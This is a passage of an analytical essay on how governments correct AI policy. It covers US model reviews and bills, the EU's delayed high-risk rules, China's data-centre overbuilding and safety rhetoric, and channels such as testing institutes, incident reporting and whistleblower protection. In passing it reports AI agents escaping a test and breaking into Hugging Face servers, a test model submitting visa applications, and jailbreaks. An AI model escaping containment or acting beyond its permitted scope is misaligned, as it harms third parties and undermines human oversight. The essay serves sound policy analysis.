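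Trump could also veto any such bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. A veto of the MONITOR Act would be odd, because the act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. After a veto, Trump's officials could keep approving models, but the next president could end the practice without Congress.

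In 1971 Congress ended the supersonic transport without a new law, by refusing to fund it. That power is less useful for AI. Private companies pay for frontier models, so Congress can't stop or slow them by cutting a budget line, and withholding funds can't create a duty to test them. However, Congress can investigate without the president's consent. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale told clients to expect more congressional oversight and to prepare for inquiries early in the new year. Those inquiries might make the unpublished framework public.

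Local communities have more direct power over one part of the strategy, because data centres need land and permits. Before the midterms, CSIS reported that Americans were worried about how data centres affect their communities, and that opposition was becoming a rare point of bipartisan agreement. Although this opposition is good evidence that the building programme burdens nearby residents, it does little to show whether the country needs the computing power. A developer refused in one town may also build in another.

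### How Europe postponed its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but most of its duties were to start later. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems used for decisions about people, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Others are part of regulated products such as medical devices. Providers have to manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for those in products.

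Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards for complying with the EU's AI Act, but the European standards bodies fell behind schedule in 2025. That July, dozens of large European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. A spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, ruled out any pause, but the Commission proposed one on 19 November.

Under the European Commission's proposal, the duties would start once standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for products. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states preferred certainty, and agreed on fixed dates on 7 May 2026, less than three months before the first of the original deadlines.

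| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| In regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Supporters regard the delay as a correction, because enforcing duties before anyone had agreed how to meet them would have imposed costs on companies without necessarily making their systems safer. The original timetable was based on the assumption that the standards would be ready, and they were not.

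Critics regard the delay as a retreat under pressure from industry. More than a hundred civil society groups called the wider package of changes, which also affected data protection, a historic rollback of digital rights. Even if there is a good reason for the delay, it will harm people who needed the protection that the original law promised, such as job applicants whom a faulty hiring system rejects in early 2027.

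The evidence supports seeing the delay as a correction of the timetable, because the missing standards were a real failure and the main duties survive. It does not show that the duties themselves were wrong, although some companies would like to treat the delay as an admission that they were. The negotiators also chose fixed dates, so the delay no longer depends on the missing standards that justified it. Companies will have until December 2027 even if the standards are finished early that year. A second postponement after the standards are ready would be strong evidence for the critics' view.

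The Commission reversed course about four and a half months after publicly refusing to delay the duties. It could point to the late standards as a reason, and companies had been asking for the delay. Bringing the duties forward would have been a much harder test of whether the EU can admit a mistake.

### How the cases compare

South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, made the quickest reversal of 2026. In April, he withdrew a draft national AI policy within weeks of publishing it because its references included sources that did not exist. The policy had not taken effect, so nobody depended on it yet.

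| Case | When decision-makers knew | Time to act | Size of change | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review of new models | April 2026 | About 2 months | Voluntary on paper, often compulsory in practice | Uncertain, as no statute requires it |
| US controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Days | Both models offline | Less than 3 weeks |
| US developers sharing models with Britain | Unknown | Unknown | Small | Too early to say |
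| EU high-risk duties | During 2025 | About a year | Start delayed by 12 or 16 months | Until December 2027 and August 2028 |
| South Africa's draft policy | April 2026 | Days or weeks | Whole draft withdrawn | Until a new draft |

American officials acted faster than the British ministers who doubted Concorde, largely because Trump could use executive orders and the Commerce Department's existing powers. That speed also makes their decisions easier to get wrong and to undo. If the cybersecurity experts were right that rival models shared the flaw, the June controls punished one company and left most of the danger in place. The review system also could not stop a Chinese lab from releasing a model as capable as Mythos.

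The EU took longer because it had to change a law, but companies and citizens could read the proposal, object to it and see the new dates. In the autumn of 2026, an American developer could not look up the rules on whether it was allowed to release its next model.

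## How China has adjusted its AI strategy since 2017

China's government has changed direction on AI three times since 2017 while keeping its goal of leading the world in the technology. It can rewrite a rule within months and seldom has to explain why, so outsiders often can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or its priorities had changed.

### Four periods with one goal

In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) divide the country's AI policy up to mid-2025 into four periods. They argue that China's leaders loosen control over AI companies when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong.

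| Period | What set it off | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion, 2017 to early 2020 | Belief that China had to catch up with the United States | Offered subsidies and investment funds, with few rules |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Confidence in Chinese AI, a strong economy and worry about party control | Fined technology companies and regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
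| Catch-up, late 2022 to early 2025 | ChatGPT, American chip controls and an economic slump | Softened its rules for generative AI and delayed a general AI law |
| After DeepSeek, from early 2025 | A Chinese model close to the best American ones, in a weak economy | Pushed AI into every industry and watched leading researchers more closely |

The crackdown was mainly a change in political priorities. By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, so light regulation was not obviously failing to build an AI industry. Recommendation algorithms were the one real problem by the party's own standards, because they were replacing official top stories with whatever each user liked. But the campaign went far beyond algorithms. Regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and the government all but destroyed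 the private tutoring industry. The economy grew 8.4% in 2021, so the government seemed able to withstand the damage.

The loosening of AI regulation after 2022 comes closer to a course correction. ChatGPT showed that China was behind in generative AI despite years of heavy investment. In April 2023 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, a standard no developer could have met. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version in July adopted many of their suggestions.

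This correction was easy because the draft had not taken effect and no senior leader had publicly committed to it. The government also badly needed growth, with youth unemployment at 21.3% that June, so it might have softened the rules even if they had been workable.

Singer and Sheehan's theory fits the first three periods well, but they built it from those periods. They acknowledge that it gives no clear prediction for the fourth because China's AI companies now look strong while its economy looks weak.

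China has kept the goal of leading the world in AI through every change to its strategy. In the 2017 plan, the State Council aimed to achieve this by 2030. In the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, the government promises "extraordinary measures" to get there, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). In July 2026, Xi Jinping put the value of China's "core smart economy industries" at 1 trillion yuan or more. If he was counting the same industries as the 2017 plan, China has reached its 2030 target for the core AI industry about four years early. That would give Xi little reason to reconsider the goal, although it would not make China the world leader.

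### Why local governments built too many data centres

Data centres are the clearest case of China's leaders publicly acknowledging that part of the AI strategy was going wrong. After 2017, provinces and cities competed to become AI hubs by building research parks and offering subsidies. Singer and Sheehan saw a similar rush after DeepSeek's success in 2025, even though many local governments were by then deep in debt.

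In *地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”*, the Chinese economists Sheng, Wang and Long (2026) report that nearly 150 AI computing centres were operating in November 2024 and almost 400 more were planned or under construction. Local governments and the companies through which they borrow made up about 35% of the investors.

The rush to build AI centres is due partly to official targets but more to the fall of the property market. Local governments used to rely on land sales for revenue, and Sheng and colleagues argue that many now hope AI centres will replace that income. They think this is an illusion, because property and its suppliers employed tens of millions of people, while a centre with a thousand AI chips needs only a few dozen to run it. Its equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete within three to five years.

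Local leaders may have built such computing centres anyway because of how their superiors judge them. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) say these leaders are judged on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation, and social stability. A new computing centre counts as innovation as soon as it opens, but its idle servers become obvious only a year or two later, when the official responsible may have moved to a better post.

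Beijing also made it easier for local governments to borrow for computing projects. In December 2024 the State Council's general office let them use special bonds as equity in these projects, and raised its ceiling on this kind of financing from 25% to 30%. Nine months earlier, Xi had warned local governments not to create "industry bubbles". Officials who wanted to build could reasonably have given more weight to the new financing than to his warning.

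### From a public rebuke to new rules

Xi returned to the subject in July 2025 at a meeting on urban development. He complained that new projects were always in AI, computing power or electric vehicles, and asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" The party's main newspaper printed the question on its front page. State media rarely publish remarks this blunt, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke*.

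In August 2025, Zhang Kailin of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, promised to prevent "disorderly competition" and a "follow-the-crowd" approach to AI, Fortune reported. In November, Vice-Premier He Lifeng told provincial governments to stop duplicating high-tech projects (Li, 2025, *China's vice premier warns of wasteful overlap in drive for tech leadership*).

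The five-year plan of March 2026 turned these warnings into policy, though in soft language. In Euclera's English translation, the government promises "orderly development" of computing infrastructure, built mainly around national hubs. It will support "moderately expanding" capacity in other regions "with suitable conditions", to serve users who need fast responses. It also promises to monitor computing power nationally. Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's forum on the plan, reads this as Beijing taking back control over where data centres go. But the chapter on computing contains no quota or ban, and it does not define "suitable conditions", so local officials can claim that their regions have them.

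A firmer rule introduced in July 2026 requires developers to plan new data centres together with renewable power projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026). This should rule out some bad sites, but it could still allow centres that have plenty of wind power and no customers.

That same month, towns and counties were still competing for data centres. Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, describes a plan to spend 100 billion yuan on a computing park on a barren island in Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong. Jiashan county in Zhejiang had just opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan centre. In August, The Straits Times reported in *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026) that heavily indebted Guizhou province was also still expanding its data centres, with limited benefits for local people.

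These projects do not prove the correction has failed. Jiashan borders Shanghai, so it has customers nearby, and Guizhou has the cool climate and clean power that Beijing wants. Shatian's park is a better test of the correction because it will cost twenty times as much as Jiashan's and the town has only just announced it. If Beijing lets it go ahead without signed customers, the phrase "suitable conditions" means very little.

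Beijing's own plans have meanwhile grown. In June it was drafting a national network of data centres that would cost about $295 billion over five years and use 80% Chinese technology, according to Constantin's *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (2026). Gestión's *Data centers* (2026) calls the plan Beijing's most aggressive effort yet to lay the foundations for Chinese AI. In August the government set a target of 9,800 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second) of AI computing capacity by 2030, more than five times the 2025 level, according to People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026). The leadership evidently objected to where local governments were building, not to how much China was building overall.

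Reaching the target would take growth of about 40% a year from the June 2026 level, much slower than the recent pace. The target could therefore slow growth if local officials treated it as a limit, but they have not always treated national targets that way. The 2025 energy storage targets that 26 provinces published added up to more than double the national target.

### What a utilisation rate of 71.4% can show

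China's AI computing capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, reaching 2,185 exaflops, and the country was using 71.4% of its computing facilities, according to industry ministry data in Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026). But Sheng and colleagues cite an estimate from a research institute at Inspur, a Chinese server maker, that the country's AI computing centres use only about 30% of their computing power on average.

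Both figures could be right, because people in the industry mean at least five different things by "utilisation". Huxiu's *中国AI算力建设面临有效供给不足与部分智算中心低利用率并存矛盾* (2026) distinguishes them:

- the share of racks that contain equipment
- the share of installed equipment that is switched on
- how hard the chips are working
- how much of that work advances the training of a model, after delays and breakdowns
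- how much of the computing power finds a commercial use

One data centre in western China had filled less than half of its racks and was using less than 30% of the servers in them, so it was using less than 15% of its full capacity. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

The ministry's figure also covers all kinds of computing facilities, and a national average can hide a lot of waste. Suppose a fifth of capacity is in poorly planned local centres that are 30% used, and big technology companies and telecoms operators use 82% of the rest. The national average would still be almost 72%.

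The growth figure is even weaker evidence about overbuilding. It measures computing power, which rises when an operator replaces old chips with better ones, even if nobody builds anything. It also doesn't measure whether the new machines are in sensible places.

Another reason for caution is that the industry ministry both publishes the figures and promotes the construction of computing centres. Those who supply it with local data have had a stronger motive to exaggerate since July 2025, because idle servers now look like defiance of Xi. The ministry is setting up an automated national monitoring system, whose data should be harder to falsify than written reports. Until outsiders can see how the ministry defines and collects the data, the 71.4% figure is weak evidence that the correction has worked.

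Foreign estimates are no more consistent. A JPMorgan report cited an estimate that as many as 80% of China's data centres might be idle, but Huxiu objects that this figure mixes ordinary data centres with those built for AI. Estimates of China's total capacity differed by a factor of fifteen before *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counted more than 1,000 facilities, building by building. That count is the best outside check, and it found high vacancy alongside a shortage of capacity suitable for AI.

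China seems to have too much of the wrong kind of computing power. In 2023 and 2024, many local governments planned data centres for companies that would train large models from scratch. But most companies only wanted to run or adapt existing models, which works best close to their users. Huxiu adds that Chinese AI chips are harder to use than Nvidia's because their software is less developed, so some customers avoid them even when they are available.

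### Xi's warning about losing control of AI

Safety is a newer part of the strategy, and it is harder to tell whether anything has changed. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. He also said governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

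In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, though he had used similar language in January about future technologies in general. Other Chinese officials had raised the danger much earlier. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations warned that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to "press the stop button". MIRI, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes him in its collection of such statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

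The 15th Five-Year Plan has more on AI safety than the 14th, including risk management over the whole life of an AI system. But *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the only specific dangers the plan mentions are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Legislators added some AI safety language to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but a comprehensive AI law still did not look imminent in March 2026.

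China has made more progress on new institutions than on new laws. In early 2025 Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of organisations that presents itself as a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, describes a growing group of model testers around it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which runs a large testing platform called OpenCompass, is probably the most technically capable of these. But it also builds its own models, and Triolo found little public evidence that it has the legal power to examine a competitor's model before release.

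Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference, found that China's leading developers generally treat safety as a legal requirement rather than a research priority. Regulators still concentrate on keeping politically sensitive material out of models' answers. Several people told him that American chip controls make AI less safe by leaving developers less computing power for testing. That may be partly true, but developers who want more chips have a reason to make the argument.

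Some experts believe that China's leaders have reassessed the risk. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group points out that they could treat dangerous models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. Now that Chinese models are near the frontier, China faces that danger too. On this view, Xi's speech was an early sign of stricter policy. Schaefer expects more testing before release and tighter limits on what companies can publish.

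Others see the shift as diplomacy. Xi was also celebrating the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body whose 29 founding members include no major Western democracy. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes. A leader recruiting members for such a body has good reason to sound responsible, whatever he privately thinks of the risk. Lu herself leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

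Xi may well be worried and also see an advantage in saying so. Beijing's willingness to accept a setback would be a better guide to his priorities than his statements. It could, for example, delay a leading Chinese model because testers could not show that people would stay in control of it. None of these experts cites such a case. In July, news organisations reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its best models, but Arcesati notes that the motive could be to keep valuable knowledge at home. For now, most of the change is in what Chinese leaders say, so it does not yet count as a course correction.

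### Why local officials take the blame

When Xi asked whether every province needed AI projects, he was criticising the officials who had carried out the strategy, not the people who had designed it. This let him change the means without withdrawing anything he had promised. He could present himself as having spotted the waste, so he faced no political penalty at home for changing course. Elected leaders blame their subordinates too, but an opposition party can ask who gave the orders, which a provincial governor in China can't safely ask Xi in public.

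Blaming local officials probably sped up the correction, since Xi might have waited much longer if he had to admit a mistake of his own first. The criticism is also partly fair, because many local governments built before finding customers.

But it does not address Beijing's own role. Local officials were responding to central targets and using a form of borrowing that Beijing had expanded. They also work in a system that has rewarded quick adoption of central policies since 2013, according to a study of Chinese policy documents by Luo and colleagues. The pressure to buy Chinese chips comes from American export controls and Beijing's drive for self-reliance, not from mayors. Mayors who see China's target of 9,800 exaflops by 2030 may still conclude that building is the safest choice, and those with idle servers have a new reason to hide them.

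Sheng and colleagues propose changing the incentives. Beijing would issue a yellow warning when utilisation fell below 40% and a red one below 30%. Regions under a warning would have to stop approving new centres and would receive a smaller bond quota the next year. Officials who closed wasteful projects early would earn credit. This would be a true trigger, but its effect would depend on how utilisation is defined. The average AI centre is close to a red warning by the Inspur estimate but far from even a yellow one by the ministry's figure.

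### Speed, size and durability

On the four measures used for other governments, China's record varies with what its leaders stood to lose.

| Case | When leaders knew | Time to act | Size of change | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules | April to July 2023 | 3 months or less | Unworkable demands softened | At least two years |
| Local data centres | Between March 2024 and July 2025 | 8 months from Xi's question to the five-year plan, a year to the power rule | Modest limits on where to build, with a higher national target | Too early to say |
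| Loss of control of AI | Officials raised it by 2023 | No comprehensive law by mid-2026 | Mostly wording, plus testers with little known legal power | Too early to say |

The response in the data-centre case looks slower when measured from March 2024, when Xi warned about bubbles. The five-year plan came two years later, and Beijing also loosened the rules on borrowing in that time. But Xi's warning covered emerging industries in general, so it does not show that he already knew about idle computing centres.

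None of these corrections required Xi to admit he had been wrong, but a failure of chip self-reliance could one day do so. In 2018 he told leading scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies, and the planned national network would apply that belief on a huge scale. If Chinese chips left the network half idle, he could not easily blame the provinces, because Beijing would have chosen the chips. He might still reverse the policy without admitting anything, as he did with zero-COVID. Outsiders would then learn more from the data centres' purchases than from his speeches.

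## Ways to get bad news to decision-makers

China's central government can't easily tell whether local governments have stopped building unneeded data centres, because those governments help supply the figures. Elected governments have the same difficulty whenever they ask an agency or a company to report on itself. Governments can take measurements themselves, collect reports of mishaps, protect employees who speak up, or try a policy in a few places before adopting it everywhere. Each method addresses a different reason bad news fails to reach decision-makers, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

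### Readings that officials can't edit

Officials who measure their own performance can change the numbers. Until about 2012, Chinese cities monitored their own air and reported how many "Blue Sky Days" they had. Suspiciously many days were just clean enough to count. Between 2013 and 2015, China built a national network of about 1,500 automated stations across 367 cities, according to a 2026 discussion of *Strategic Capture Of Monitors*.

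Cities switched to automated monitoring on different days, which let researchers estimate how much pollution officials had been hiding. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported levels of PM10, particles less than ten micrometres across, just before and after each switch. The air should hardly change overnight, so a sudden jump must come from how people measured or reported it. Across 654 comparisons, reported PM10 immediately rose 35% and stayed higher. If the automated readings were right, the earlier reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution.

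Part of the jump in reported pollution could be technical, because new equipment can give different readings from old equipment. But Greenstone and colleagues also found that under-reporting had been greater in poorer cities, and a technical difference would not obviously depend on a city's income. Under-reporting had also been greater in more polluted cities, where officials had more to hide. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch, which suggests that people would have bought more protection earlier if they had known the truth.

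Officials may find ways round the new system. Even if they can't edit a reading, they may still be able to do business with whoever takes it. *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* presents evidence from Chinese pollution control that collusive ties formed through procurement after a reform, and that under-reporting followed.

In an AI strategy, the closest equivalent is a meter that sends data on each computing centre's chip use directly to the capital. China's industry ministry is setting up a similar system. In a democracy, the national audit office could collect the same data and publish it, so that people outside the ministry funding the centres could see it too. A meter is much less useful for a research programme, because no instrument can measure whether the ideas are good.

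### Government testing of AI models

Governments also rely on AI companies to tell them how dangerous the companies' models are. A strategy that leaves safety to developers will fail if they miss a danger or keep quiet about it. A government that tests the models itself can discover such a failure sooner.

Britain set up its AI Security Institute for this purpose in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. But it has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on developers' goodwill, which gives it a reason not to embarrass them. Other governments can also interfere, as the Trump administration did when it asked American developers to withhold unreleased models from the institute, a request it dropped in October 2026.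 Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

The AI Security Institute belongs to Britain's science and technology department, so ministers have a large say over its funding and leadership. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), its new vice-chair also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Its directors can also reach the top of government directly. De Zoete and Burnikell sent their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 29 November, and his office published it the next day.

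The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department and has had a less stable year. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Fall resigned in July after three months and that the head of CAISI's parent agency became acting director. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cyber officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November CAISI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

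Moving testers into the White House could make bad news more or less likely to reach the leader. In the earlier example, where each of five levels of officials passed on bad news 80% of the time, removing two levels would raise the overall chance from 33% to 51%. But the testers would then work for people whose policy their findings might discredit. If that led the first of the three remaining levels to pass on bad news only 50% of the time, the overall chance would fall to 32%.

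Both bodies have survived a change of governing party. Britain's Labour government kept the institute that the Conservatives had founded, and Trump kept Biden's. Either government could probably have closed its institute almost as easily as kept it, since neither body had a law of its own protecting it.

Of the three American bills of December 2026, the SAFE AI Act would give the government the earliest warning, because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, as Hashim and colleagues explain. The other two bills rely on independent organisations.

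How independent such organisations are depends on who chooses and pays them. The companies that signed Trump's accord will hire their own auditors, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned to factories at random and paid from a central fund. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than those the factories chose and paid, and the factories they audited then polluted less. AI regulators could copy this arrangement, but they would have few auditors to assign because few organisations can test a frontier model.

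Without waiting for a legislature, China could give its testers the power to examine any model. It would then have to decide who should use that power, because its most capable testing laboratory also builds models.

### Incident reports and the fear of blame

Testers find only the problems they think to look for. Many others are discovered when something goes wrong, but the people involved may hide what happened to avoid blame.

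Civil aviation has the longest experience of getting bad news to decision-makers. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ridge. That airline had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told the rest of the industry.

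The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which had no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics now send NASA accounts of what happened, and analysts remove names and identifying details before passing on the lessons. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

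NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports. They can't be used to measure how common a hazard is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report what they saw. Flying has also become safer for many reasons, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed. The failure of the FAA's own scheme is still a useful comparison, because the main difference between it and NASA's was who received the reports.

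The current American approach to AI incidents is closer to the FAA's first attempt. The White House task force that began requiring incident reports in October 2026 also shapes AI policy. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". According to Stan, one of those leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build the reporting system, which should give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards).

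There is a good case for being strict. Aydogan reports that an Anthropic test model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August, yet the State Department did not hear from the company until October. AI developers are also large companies, not individual pilots, and few people would let a company escape all consequences for a break-in just because it had filed a report.

Aviation uses two reporting systems. Airlines must immediately notify accident investigators of crashes and certain serious incidents, while a confidential system collects reports of mistakes that did no harm. The task force has concentrated on mandatory reporting, so an engineer who notices that a model almost escaped from its test environment still needs a way to report it without the report reaching a regulator or a manager.

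China has a confidential reporting system for aviation too, so the method can work without a free press. But it depends on people believing their names will stay hidden. A pilot's mistake doesn't embarrass anyone in power, but a report that a favoured chip factory is making faulty chips might. An official who wanted to know who wrote that report could probably find out.

### Protection for people who report problems

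Employees who know about a danger that their employer would rather not disclose need protection from that employer. American law gives AI workers little such protection.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported it. Most laws protecting private-sector employees cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, but the most serious risks from frontier models are often still legal.

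| Law or proposal | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal employees | Wrongdoing, or a "substantial and specific" danger to the public |
| California's SB 53 | Employees of large AI developers | Risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI workers | Breaches of law, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, safety or national security |
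| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, including contractors | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 |

An official in a failing federal AI programme therefore has better legal protection than an engineer at the company supplying it. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the proposed act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Democratic Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the act's best chance of reaching a vote.

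European law gives workers more help with proof. A dismissed employee can rarely prove the employer's motive. Under the EU directive, if a worker reports a breach and then suffers harm, the employer must prove that it acted for some other reason. But the directive only protects reports of lawbreaking, which don't cover every serious danger. The EU may have weakened this protection by postponing its high-risk rules, because a company can't break a rule that isn't yet in force. Until December 2027, someone who reports a badly tested hiring system may have to show that it breaks some other law, such as data protection law.

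Motives are hard to prove, which matters in the dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026. In July, the company's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. OpenAI then fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

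Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.

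Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information was shared. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help a safety investigation. Whichever account is right, staff who have seen colleagues lose their jobs after talking to an evaluator may say less to the next one, and the researchers said they feared this had already started.

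Grassley's bill might not have settled the case either, because a court would still have had to decide whether the researchers had disclosed a danger and whether they were dismissed for doing so. Later in October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on its models until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). From January, their party can also use the subpoena powers of House committees.

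A centralised system can offer informants rewards and hotlines, but they can rely on its promises only while its leaders choose to keep them. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. Investigators from Beijing had the reprimand withdrawn in March, after he had died of COVID. The central government wanted to hear such warnings, at least in hindsight, but no court or newspaper could have protected Li when he warned his colleagues.

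### Pilots that flatter the policy

A government may also get no warning because nobody yet knows that a policy will fail. A pilot, in which a few places try the policy first, is supposed to reveal the problem before it does much harm. China has used pilots more systematically than almost any other country.

Wang and Yang (2025) found in *Policy Experimentation in China* that most of the country's policy experiments since 1980 took place in unusually favourable places. Local politicians also put in extra effort and resources that they could not repeat when the policy went national. The central government did not fully allow for either problem when it interpreted the results, so Wang and Yang conclude that the experiments distorted national policy.

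Suppose Beijing wants to put AI tutors in every school. The tutors would raise test scores by 2 points in an average county, but the programme is worth its cost only if the gain is at least 4. The pilot counties have better schools and faster internet, which adds 3 points. Their leaders, who hope for promotion, assign their best teachers to the project, which adds another 3. Beijing therefore sees a gain of 8 points. Even if it subtracts 3 for the better schools and internet, the remaining 5 points still seem to justify a national rollout, which would raise scores by only 2.

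A failed pilot is therefore much better evidence than a successful one. If AI tutors don't help in a rich county with an ambitious leader, they are unlikely to help elsewhere, and Beijing can drop them with some confidence.

Choosing the counties by lottery would avoid a bias towards favourable places, but leaders of the chosen counties would still have a strong incentive to try unusually hard. Beijing could limit the pilot to the budget and staff that every county would get, and judge local leaders on accurate reporting instead of high scores. It could also keep measuring results after the original leader leaves.

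Even honestly run pilots are a poor test of some parts of an AI strategy. One subsidised computing centre may fill up with customers from several provinces, but if every city then builds one, the centres will all compete for the same customers.

In a federal democracy, state laws work something like pilots for national ones. California's SB 53 lets Congress see how developers respond to safety rules before it writes its own. California is not a randomly chosen test site, however, since many leading developers are based there. The bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years would also have stopped Congress from learning from them.

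### Inspections and petitions

Journalists in a democracy can investigate a programme without asking the people who run it. China's leaders restrict the press, but they still need some of the information it would provide, so they send inspectors and let citizens petition higher levels of government.

Inspectors can check only some computing centres. If Beijing inspected a random tenth of them each year, a centre would have a 27% chance of at least one visit during an official's three-year posting. With severe punishment, that chance might be enough to deter officials from lying, but they would also have a stronger reason to mislead any inspectors who came. Surprise visits help, because a manager with a week's notice can make an idle centre look busy.

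Petitions cost the government less than inspections, and petitioners often know more than inspectors. But local officials have sent people to Beijing to intercept petitioners, because many petitions made their area look badly run. People also petition mostly about harm to themselves. They will complain about a data centre that took their land or keeps them awake at night, but no one has much reason to travel to Beijing over an idle one, which wastes only a little of each person's money.

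The bigger difference from a free press is that the leadership chooses what inspectors examine. Inspectors are good at finding a mayor who has built a useless computing park, but they are unlikely to report that the national target behind it is too high, or that Beijing is wrong to insist on Chinese chips. Petitioners who raised such questions would be criticising the people they were asking for help. These channels can therefore correct how officials carry out a strategy without correcting mistakes in the strategy itself.

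### Leaders who don't want to know

These methods help little if the leader does not want to hear bad news. Mao read Peng Dehuai's criticism of the Great Leap Forward and purged him for it. British ministers kept funding Concorde after the cabinet secretary gave them a frank warning about it.

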